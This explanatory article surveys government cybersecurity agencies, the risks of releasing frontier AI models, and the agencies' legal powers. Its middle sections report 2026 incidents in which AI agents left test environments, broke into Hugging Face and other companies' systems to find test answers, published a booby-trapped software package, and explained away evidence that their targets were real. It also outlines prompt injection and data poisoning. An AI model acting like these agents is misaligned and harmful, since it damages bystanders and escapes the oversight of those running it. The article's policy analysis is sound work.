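# Government cybersecurity agencies and the risks of newly released AI systems

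## National cybersecurity agencies and the AI systems they now watch

A national cybersecurity agency is the government body that leads a country's civilian cyber defence. It helps companies, public services and individuals keep intruders out of their computers and recover from break-ins. Two of the best known are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the United Kingdom. Governments set these agencies up to protect networks that ran on conventional software. Since 2023 the agencies have also regularly published guidance, threat assessments and warnings about artificial intelligence (AI), including AI models whose capabilities even their developers do not fully know.

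### What the agencies do all day

Most of these agencies' work has little to do with AI. Analysts gather information from intelligence services, victims and security companies on who is attacking whom and how. They publish some of it in advisories, which are short notices to administrators about flaws in specific products and how to deal with them. Other staff write guidance on good practice, such as how to keep backups or how fast to install updates.

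The agency also helps victims of serious attacks. In a 2018 brochure the NCSC offered organisations under attack technical advice and, in some cases, its own responders. It could also draw on intelligence to identify the attacker and check for other victims. In its 2025 review the agency counted 429 incidents and classed 204 of them as "nationally significant", according to POST, the UK Parliament's research office for science and technology. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, later said that in the year to May 2026 the agency had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and the organisations around it. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that Horne linked about 75% of these incidents to states.

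AI added to the workload of agency staff who were already busy, and the American agency, CISA, was short-staffed. In November 2026 it was rebuilding after staff cuts and had gone nearly 22 months without a permanent director, according to Nextgov's *Trump nominates Palantir security chief Michael LoSapio to lead CISA* (2026).

These are the main agencies:

- CISA, part of the US Department of Homeland Security, defends federal civilian networks and coordinates the protection of critical infrastructure.
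- The cybersecurity directorate of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, looks after military and classified systems and the companies that supply them.
- The NCSC, which the UK government formed in 2016 from parts of the intelligence services GCHQ and MI5, is the country's technical authority on cybersecurity and belongs to GCHQ.
- Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets security standards for the federal administration, certifies products and warns the public about insecure ones.
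- ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, advises EU institutions and member states but does not run any country's defence.
- The Australian Cyber Security Centre is the public-facing cyber arm of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency.
- The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security does the same job within Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment.
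- New Zealand's own NCSC sits inside that country's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau.

Five of the eight agencies are part of intelligence services, which gives them insight into hostile states that no company has. It also makes them harder for outsiders to scrutinise. For example, information that the British NCSC holds is exempt from freedom of information requests.

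AI evaluation institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models, do related work. The UK has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the US has a centre at the Commerce Department called CAISSI, which was CAISI until the government renamed it in 2026. Events in December 2026 show how the British bodies divide the work. AISI reported that two models had solved the hardest simulated network it had built for hacking tests. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC responded to that result by telling organisations to expose less to the internet and install fixes within hours. The agency's own post was titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

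The NCSC told victims in the 2018 brochure, "We are not a regulator." A regulator enforces rules and can usually investigate and fine those who break them. The NCSC encourages victims to think about their duties under data protection law but leaves the reporting to them, and it shares their information only with permission or in highly exceptional circumstances. Keeping the roles apart is practical because a company that expects a fine may not ask for help. The separation is less clear in the United States, where CISA can give binding orders to federal civilian agencies, and in Germany, where the BSI supervises some companies.

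### A short vocabulary

Suppose the server that a company's employees use to log in from home gives control to anyone who sends it a certain malformed login request. The mistake in the server's software is a vulnerability, a script that sends the request and takes control is an exploit, and the manufacturer's correction is a patch. If attackers know of the vulnerability before the manufacturer has a patch, it is called a zero-day, because the manufacturer has had zero days to fix it.

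A patch protects only those who install it, and it also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding, in its 2026 annual review, that even state-linked hackers often get in through flaws for which a patch had long been available. Much of cyber defence is therefore a race between people installing patches and people writing exploits, and anything that speeds up the search for flaws or the writing of exploits changes the odds for everyone. This matters most for critical infrastructure: the power grids, water works, hospitals, banks and telephone networks whose failure would endanger the public.

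A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. It is usually a model plus ordinary software that passes the model's commands to a computer and feeds the results back until the task is done. Developers keep many models on their own servers and sell access through an interface (an API), which lets them refuse a request or close an account. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. The developer cannot recall the model or see what people do with it.

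### Three risks under one name

"AI cyber risk" can mean quite different things, with different victims and different remedies.

Attackers may target the AI system itself. Specialists use the term "adversarial machine learning" for attacks on weaknesses peculiar to systems that learn from data. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. An attacker can also corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), or copy a model by collecting its answers to many carefully chosen queries. The company that builds or operates the system is best placed to prevent these attacks.

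Attacks by people who use AI as a tool can also harm victims who have never used AI. Hostile actors will probably keep the same goals but pursue them faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, according to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the agency reported a "marked rise" in such attacks since September. Attackers had repurposed agent software that security testers use to probe their clients' networks. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) gives no figure for the rise, so its size is hard to judge, but its description of the attacks is specific. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched exhaustively and cost little to run, partly because of cheap open models. They exploited no new weaknesses. They were also noisy, which makes them easy to detect unless someone builds a stealthier version. The defence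 is still mostly patches, passwords and fewer machines on the open internet.

Harm can also come from an AI agent that nobody told to attack. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations over the summer of 2026. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. In the best-known case, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) described the agent as pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. Because there is no hostile person to deter or arrest in such cases, prevention falls to whoever runs the agent, who decides what it can reach, which credentials it holds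 and who monitors it.

The categories overlap in some cases. An agent with access to a company's files might read a web page containing planted instructions and then delete the files. This would begin as an attack on an AI system and end as damage done by an agent against its owner's wishes. Still, officials have found a similar division useful. In its 2024 guidelines for critical infrastructure, CISA distinguished attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Rolls Out New Guidelines to Mitigate AI Risks*.

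CISA's category of failures covers any deficiency in how people plan, build or run an AI tool, and IBM's *Inside the DHS’s AI security guidelines for critical infrastructure* lists autonomy as just one example. In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate later warned that models used in plants and utilities might drift away from the process they are supposed to describe, and that AI might bypass a safety procedure. Those failures occur inside the operator's own plant, whereas an agent that breaks into someone else's network fits the 2024 scheme only loosely.

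### From software to be secured to something to watch

The agencies first focused on the risk of attacks against AI systems. In August 2023 the NCSC warned that prompt injection appeared to be a fundamental flaw in large language models, as The Record noted that November. On 27 November 2023, less than a month after the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit, the NCSC, CISA and 21 partner agencies published the *Guidelines for secure AI system development*. In *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, Claire W (2023), writing for the NCSC's policy team, linked the guidelines to the summit through the principle of "secure by design", under which manufacturers build security in from the start instead of leaving it to their customers.

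The agencies wrote for "providers", meaning companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market, and CISA stressed that the advice applied to all types of AI, not only frontier models. The Australian Signals Directorate (2023), one of the partners, published the text, which covers design, development, deployment and operation. Much of it would look familiar to software engineers. The agencies advise providers to treat a third-party model as untrusted code, since loading the file could let an attacker run commands on the machine. Providers should also log what users type in, restrict the actions that an AI component can trigger, and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each model so that customers can detect tampering. They should tell customers about any remaining risks, because customers seldom have the visibility or expertise to find them.

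The agencies' omissions matter more for later events. They told providers to release a system only after a security evaluation, which could include red teaming (testers playing the part of attackers), but placed tests for "safety or fairness" out of scope. They also told providers to prevent malicious use and briefly noted that AI opens up new, automated forms of attack, but they offered no method for testing how much a model could help an attacker or what an agent might do unprompted. In 2023 they treated an AI system as software that somebody might break into. The document was entirely advisory, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the organisations that contributed to it.

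The agencies also considered misuse. Two weeks earlier, CISA's *Roadmap for AI* (2023), a plan for the agency's own work, had listed protecting critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI as one of five lines of effort. CISA has since moved the roadmap to an archive of material that may not reflect current policy. The NCSC followed in January 2024 with an assessment of AI's near-term impact on the cyber threat. By May 2025, it judged it "highly likely" that the most significant development up to 2027 would come from AI that helps people find vulnerabilities and write exploits.

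In 2026, NCSC New Zealand's article *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* reported that, according to Anthropic, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model could find zero-days and turn them into working exploits on its own. The article added that defenders could use such models to check their own code. That June, the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that frontier AI would transform attack and defence within months.

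The emphasis varies even within one agency. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argued in September 2026 that attackers can hand work to AI more freely than defenders can. An exploit either works or fails, which gives an automated tool a clear signal that defence lacks. A clumsy defensive step, such as a patch that takes down the staff's remote access, can also cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Six weeks later the agency wrote in its annual review that the structural advantage "will remain with defenders" if they invest, because they own the network and can change it. The two views are compatible if Chismon means the next year or two and the agency means a longer period. An organisation deciding what to do this month should probably give more weight to Chismon's view.

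The agency also uses the technology it warns about. Project DROMOS tested frontier AI on the British government's own networks. Officials planned it as a four-week pilot, then expanded it into live systems, where it found hundreds of potential security issues. A warning that scared defenders away from such tools would also do harm, because they could miss issues like these.

Cybersecurity agencies usually issue advisories about a known flaw in a known product, normally with a patch that readers can install. A new frontier model may have no such flaw. The concern is what it can do, which its developer may have measured only in part, and if the weights are public, the developer can't withdraw the model. This makes it hard for agencies to decide what to do when a company releases a system whose risks nobody yet knows.

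## What it means to release an AI system before its risks are understood

A developer releases an AI system before its risks are understood if it lets people outside the company use the system without evidence on a specific question whose answer would change who should get access or which safeguards the system needs. Such questions include whether the model can break into a company's network without human help, but usually not whether it sometimes gets the date of a battle wrong. This definition is more useful than the literal one, which covers every AI model ever released because no developer knows all of a model's risks on the day of release. An agency that used the literal definition would have to warn about every model.

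### What a developer may not know

The missing evidence may concern a flaw in the system, a capability, or the system's behaviour when it acts alone.

A flaw is a way to make the system fail or act against its user, such as wording that gets a chatbot to reveal another customer's data. Agencies know this gap best because it resembles a vulnerability in ordinary software, but some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, may have no complete fix.

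An unknown capability is something the system can do that nobody has yet measured. A model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, for example, is not a defect to repair, because it is as useful to the software's owner as to an attacker. Developers may also create such a capability as a by-product of other improvements. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking skill of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to its general strength in programming and reasoning. A developer that trains a model to program better therefore has to test how much better it has become at hacking.

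Behaviour is what the system does over many steps when no person approves each one. A model that could break into a stranger's server might never do so, or might do it once in ten thousand attempts at some other task. Behaviour also depends heavily on the setting. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked the infrastructure around it during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's instructions and control software in place, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A developer can therefore know how a model behaves in its product but know little about how it behaves in a laboratory.

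### What the developer can still undo

During internal testing, only the developer's staff and contractors run the model, and the developer can switch it off. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved in the Hugging Face intrusion and restricted researchers' access to it. But a model may also have the fewest safeguards during internal testing, because testers want to measure what it can do without them.

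In a limited release, the developer chooses which customers get access and can cut them off. But each organisation with access, including the developer's own suppliers, is another route for unauthorised users. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported that Anthropic was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a supplier days after it gave selected organisations the model.

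After a general release, anyone with an account can use the model. The developer can still tighten its filters, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it cannot take back an exploit that a customer has already written with it.

An open-weight release removes almost all of these options. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute called stripping the safeguards from such a model "trivial" in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. Frank Teruel of Arkose Labs, a security company, added that copies already downloaded will never get new filters. A developer therefore has to answer its questions about the model's capabilities before it publishes the weights, because only defenders can respond afterwards.

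### Claude Mythos Preview: a risk partly understood

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it had no plans to make the model generally available. Over a few weeks, the company had used the model to find thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

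Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic made the model available to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were meant to find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic already knew much of what the model could do, but it still lacked safeguards that would reliably block the most dangerous output. It planned to refine new safeguards on a less risky model first.

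Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The model passes certain requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to another model, Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic also released the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5, to organisations it had already approved. That group had grown to several hundred by then, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

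The release had known gaps, so Anthropic staged it. But the staging mostly addressed what a malicious customer could do with the model, and Anthropic knew less about what the model might do unasked. On 28 July, seven weeks after the public release, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine hacking test. AISI had run the test 122 times with several models, and it found that in 10 of those runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations.

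Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of these actions. The model was running without its cyber safeguards, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Fable 5, the public version of the model, has safeguards that Mythos 5 lacks, so it might never have done the same. Still, Fable 5 had been on sale for weeks before anyone discovered that Mythos 5 could behave this way.

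### The Hugging Face intrusion: harm before release

The events at OpenAI began two months before anyone outside the company noticed them. On 12 May 2026, during a training run, an AI agent left a note for other agents on a shared internal service. On 26 May, an agent reached the internet without the company's permission. One team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July did not understand its significance.

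On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out the shared service. Staff opened a security incident the next day, rebuilt the service and restarted the hacking tests. By 8 July the agents had left their test environment again. From 10 to 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a test that OpenAI had set them.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. It closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and informed law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had run the attack and reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company did not yet know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and investigators connected it to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, five days after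 Hugging Face did.

Accounts differ on which model carried out the attack. Axios described it as the latest model that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to promote. OpenAI said that an internal research model it never intended to release was mainly responsible. Agents running on a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the exploits and copied some private test data into a public dataset. There is less disagreement about the timing. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face had contained it, which is consistent with OpenAI's dates.

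OpenAI also looked into why the agents went so far. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. OpenAI didn't know what was happening partly because it had not run its monitoring software on these tests. The software reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, and the version OpenAI had in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026), security specialist Katie Moussouris said she was "taken aback" by how long the companies took to notice that summer's incidents.

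The first part of the definition does not cover this case. OpenAI had not released the research model, and nobody outside the company could use it, but intruders still got into another company's systems. For an agency, the important date is when a system can first affect outsiders, which may be months before its launch, and the system may never launch.

### Open doors at Anthropic, Meta and Google

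OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Across six of them, a Claude model got into the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

These models did not have to break out. An outside testing firm, Irregular, ran the environment, and after a misunderstanding between the two companies its machines had internet access. Anthropic's instructions told the model that they had none. The three models involved reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real:

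- Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that it was inside a real company's systems, and continued.
- Mythos 5 first reasoned that its plan would be a real attack if this were the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. It published a booby-trapped software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

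Meta confirmed a similar incident in early August, involving, according to press reports, its Muse Spark 1.1 model. Irregular attributed the incident to the same fault in its test environment and denied that there had been any "sandbox escape", as The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports. Google's Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, also in a test that Irregular ran. The public learned of this roughly four months later, when the Wall Street Journal broke the story, and Google then confirmed it on 18 September. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) explains that the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two, and it stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

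The incidents at Irregular exposed flaws in both the test environment and the models. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as a pattern of "malicious behavior". That goes too far for the cases at Irregular, where people had left the test environment open and, in Anthropic's tests, told the model that it was closed. But Anthropic's first explanation was probably too generous to the models. In July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's conduct matches what its developer intends. A month later, Anthropic also listed two alignment problems: the models explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

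### A new checkpoint: knowledge that expires

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its release and published the results. It then received a newer checkpoint under the same name, a version of the model saved later in its development. The newer version did better and completed a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed. AISI concluded in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that big jumps in capability do not always need a new release. Anyone who had planned their defences around the first results now had an outdated estimate of what the model could do.

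An estimate of a model's abilities can be too low even if the model stays the same. AISI caps how much text a model may process on each task in one of its test suites to keep scores comparable over time, and it acknowledges that the capped scores understate what the model can do. In its simulated networks, it allowed up to 40 times as much text and still expected further gains from a higher limit. A customer or an attacker who lets the same model process more text than the testers did may therefore get more out of it.

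Agencies' forecasts can also become outdated. The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to remain involved. In July 2026, Hugging Face reported an intrusion that an agent system had driven from end to end. The forecast was about attackers who build such tools on purpose, and it did warn that technical surprise was likely, but it would have been a poor guide to what happened that month.

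### Haste, and the argument for wide use

In the same assessment, the NCSC warned that, in the rush to lead the market, "there is a risk that developers will prioritise an accelerated release schedule over security". The agency grades many of its judgements on a fixed scale of probability, with terms such as "highly likely", but it did not grade this one. It identified a danger without making a prediction. The warning was about insecure systems, and therefore the problem of unknown flaws, rather than what a secure but very capable model might do.

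Events in 2026 only partly support the warning. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, and OpenAI paused some of its training after the intrusion, at considerable cost. But OpenAI also restarted its hacking tests within days of a security incident it had not fully understood. The clearest sign of haste that summer was in testing, which most people consider the cautious part of the process.

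Some people in the industry conclude instead that many risks come to light through wide use. "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," wrote Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, in a statement that OpenAI published with its first disclosure. Delangue wants every defender to have broad access to AI, and his company had practical reasons to agree. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the safety filters blocked their requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days.

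Another argument for wide use is that it can reveal rare behaviour. Anthropic found problem behaviour in about one run in 23,500, which a trial of a few hundred runs would almost certainly miss. However, AISI found it in about one run in 12 on a single challenge with internet access. The two figures come from different tasks and models, so they are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a small test in the right conditions can reveal behaviour that rarely appears in ordinary runs.

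The argument that wide use helps find flaws is most convincing when the developer can still fix them. It is a weak reason to publish the weights of a model whose capabilities nobody has measured, because the flaws would be discovered too late. Those harmed in the process may also be bystanders who never agreed to take part, as Hugging Face was.

### Which meaning an agency can use

These cases show that the definition needs to be both wider and more specific. An agency has a concrete problem to act on when a system can affect people outside the company while an identifiable question about that version, in the setting where it is used, remains unanswered. A hospital's IT department can't decide what to do based only on the claim that nobody fully understands AI, even if it is true.

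Questions about capability are the most useful to an agency because testers can often answer them before a release, and the answers help network operators decide, for example, how quickly to install patches. The agency has to record which version the testers used and how much computing power they allowed it.

An AI system's behaviour is harder to predict than the conditions in which it runs, so it makes more sense to ask about those conditions. Anthropic now asks outside testers who work with its unreleased models that have fewer safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before every test and to monitor the agents in real time. It also asks them to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that may turn out to be false. An agency could raise the same points with any developer without knowing what the next model will do.

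Some security advice applies even when the model is not understood. Most of the former officials and security specialists interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* thought existing security practice still applied, because the agents had used familiar techniques. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, thought a similar accident in government could start with an authorised security test.

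An agency can only ask about a system or incident it has heard of. In a letter to Meta, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester asked whether the company had notified any federal agency of its incident and, if so, which agency, when, and what information it gave.

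## What the law lets these agencies do

Meta had no duty to tell CISA about its incident. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents to CISA, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026), and everyone else reports voluntarily. Other laws may have required Meta to report to other authorities.

### Mandate, authority and capacity

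An agency's mandate is the set of tasks that law or government policy gives it. Its authority is its legal power to make others act, and its capacity is the staff, skills, money and access it has for the work. An agency can have any of these without the others.

CISA has a mandate to coordinate the protection of power grids and hospitals but very little authority over the companies that run them. It has also lacked capacity, with hundreds of critical vacancies still unfilled in September 2026 (Geller, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, 2026). According to *ENISA*, a study of the EU agency by the think tank interface, new EU laws kept adding to the agency's responsibilities while its requests for resources went unmet. The US Department of Commerce, by contrast, mainly handles trade and is not expected to defend the country's networks, yet in June 2026 it had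 the authority to disrupt the supply of two frontier models.

To compare countries, suppose a company is about to release a model that finds exploitable flaws in common software, such as web browsers and the servers that employees use to log in from home. The company has tested the model but has not shared the results. A cybersecurity agency would probably want to see them and tell network operators what to expect. It might also want to delay the release until the software's makers have issued patches. How much of this it can do depends on its legal powers to demand information, publish it and stop a release.

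### CISA: orders for agencies, advice for companies

CISA's founding provision, section 652 of title 6 of the US Code (*Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency*), dates from 2018. It mostly uses mild verbs (lead, coordinate, recommend, provide). CISA gives technical help to the owners of critical infrastructure "upon request". The Secretary of Homeland Security, to whom CISA's director reports, may "request additional information" from private companies about terrorist threats and other matters within the department's remit. The section contains no penalty for refusing, but it allows the director to use powers from other laws, so those laws must be checked too.

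Section 659 of the U.S. Code, *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, covers CISA's daily operations. CISA shares warnings and analysis, and sends response teams to victims that ask for them. Companies may sign agreements to exchange threat information with it, but Congress specified that the provision doesn't require them to. CISA may also publish protective measures against particular vulnerabilities, even in products that their makers no longer support. In the example, CISA could tell administrators how to protect themselves before a patch existed, but only if the company told CISA about the flaws its model had found.

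Section 659 does give CISA one power to compel, the subpoena, which is a legal order to hand over information. For example, if CISA finds a water plant's control system on the open internet with a known flaw and cannot tell who owns it, it can order a company that knows, typically the internet provider, to identify the customer. A subpoena may cover at most 20 devices or systems and can demand only basic subscriber details such as a name and address. CISA cannot use it for home computers or phones. It must coordinate with the Justice Department and notify the owner within seven days of receiving the information. CISA's *Subpoena Process* describes the purpose as "narrow". CISA could not use this power to obtain an AI developer's test results.

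CISA's strongest powers are over other government bodies. Section 3553 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary*, lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding operational directives, and CISA's director carries out this work for the Secretary. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* describes such a directive as a "compulsory direction to an agency". It can require agencies to report incidents or deal with an urgent risk. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) can revise or repeal a directive that departs from its policies.

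The Secretary can also issue an emergency directive in response to a known or reasonably suspected threat that poses a substantial risk to an agency's information security. The Secretary must use the least intrusive means for the shortest practicable period. An emergency directive can cover systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf, but only to protect the agency's information.

In the example, CISA could order federal agencies to disconnect the new model or to install certain patches within days of its release, but it could not make the company delay the release. Even within government, Congress has sometimes preferred to deal with a single product itself. In 2022 it passed a law to remove TikTok from government devices, which put OMB in charge of the standards and required it to consult several officials, including CISA's director.

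None of these provisions lets CISA compel an AI developer to submit a model for testing, disclose what it knows or delay a release. CISA can, however, require security measures on a system that a developer runs for a federal agency. When the government buys from a developer, it can also use the contract to require test results that no statute requires.

The Commerce Department, by contrast, did interrupt the supply of models. In June 2026 it told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The government was reportedly concerned about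 the models' skill at finding software flaws, a concern much like the one in the example.

Export control is poorly suited to that concern. Licences depend on who receives the technology, but American customers can misuse a hacking tool as easily as foreign ones can, and many of the people who lost access were defenders.

### The NSA and the systems CISA cannot touch

CISA's directives do not apply to national security systems, which are government systems that hold classified information or serve intelligence work, codebreaking, military command or weapons. Payroll and other routine office systems do not count merely because the military uses them. Section 3553 also excludes other Defense Department and intelligence agency systems if a breach would have a debilitating effect on those agencies' missions.

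A 1990 presidential directive made the director of the NSA the "national manager" for national security systems. In January 2022, President Biden's National Security Memorandum 8 gave the national manager the power to issue binding directives to the agencies that run those systems. This power is roughly the same as CISA's, but it covers different computers. In the example, the NSA could restrict the model on classified networks, but it would have no general authority over the developer. If a frontier model were used for both tax records and military planning, both agencies could issue orders about it, and the public would probably hear about only one agency's orders.

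### Who would have to report an intrusion by an AI agent

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its reporting requirements do not apply until CISA's rule takes effect. Covered companies will then have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, as Mascellino reported.

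Companies have not seen the final text. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, a note by the law firm Wiley, lists basic issues they may still want to dispute, including who must report and which incidents count. Many had asked for a narrower scope and less duplication of other federal rules. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

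If a covered company fails to report, CISA can ask it for information and, if that fails, issue a subpoena. Under the provision, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §681d*, CISA must also tell Congress each year how many requests and subpoenas it issued and how many cases it referred to the Attorney General. This subpoena power will be much broader than the one for finding the owner of a water plant, but it applies after an incident, so it would not help CISA learn about a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

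CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. In the break-in at Hugging Face, Hugging Face would therefore have to report if the final rule covers it, but OpenAI would not have to report merely because its agents carried out the attack. The absence of a human attacker should make no difference, because US law defines an incident by the unlawful danger to information or to a computer system, whoever or whatever causes it.

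A victim can only report an intrusion it notices, and at least two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. The developer may then be the only party able to report the intrusion, and CIRCIA probably does not require it to. The developer could have to report if the agents badly disrupted its own systems, but whether an outage like the one at OpenAI would qualify depends on a rule that the government has not made public.

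AI-specific laws tend to put the duty on the developer. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Most of the incidents it lists involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so an intrusion that exposed a few datasets might not qualify. Other governments have often done less. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

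Until CIRCIA takes effect, CISA relies on what companies choose to tell it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also abbreviated CISA, protects companies from liability when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or each other. Congress extended these protections only until 11 December 2026 in a stopgap funding bill, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026). Banks, utilities and other industries want them to continue through 2035, as DiMolfetta reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long-term renewal only if it includes a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

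If the law lapses, companies can still share information, though their lawyers may advise against it. While the law is in force, it protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators", which include details of a particular vulnerability or method of attack. A flaw that the new model discovered would qualify, but a test score showing how good the model is at discovering flaws fits less well because it describes no particular threat, even though it may be what an agency most needs to know.

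### The United Kingdom: advice from inside GCHQ

The NCSC's legal basis is that of GCHQ, which gets its functions from the Intelligence Services Act 1994. No act of Parliament created the NCSC itself. Section 3 lets GCHQ advise and assist the armed forces and government departments on protecting information, and a 2016 amendment extended this to other organisations and the general public. The NCSC can therefore advise and warn almost anyone, but this part of the law gives it no power to fine a company or demand its documents. GCHQ also has intrusive powers, which need warrants, but they were designed for intelligence purposes rather than for vetting products.

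British regulators can enforce security measures that the NCSC can only recommend. Under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, operators of essential services such as electricity and water answer to an authority for their sector. A power company that suffers a serious incident has 72 hours to tell that authority, which passes the information to GCHQ. In a bill of November 2025, ministers proposed that the NCSC receive such reports directly.

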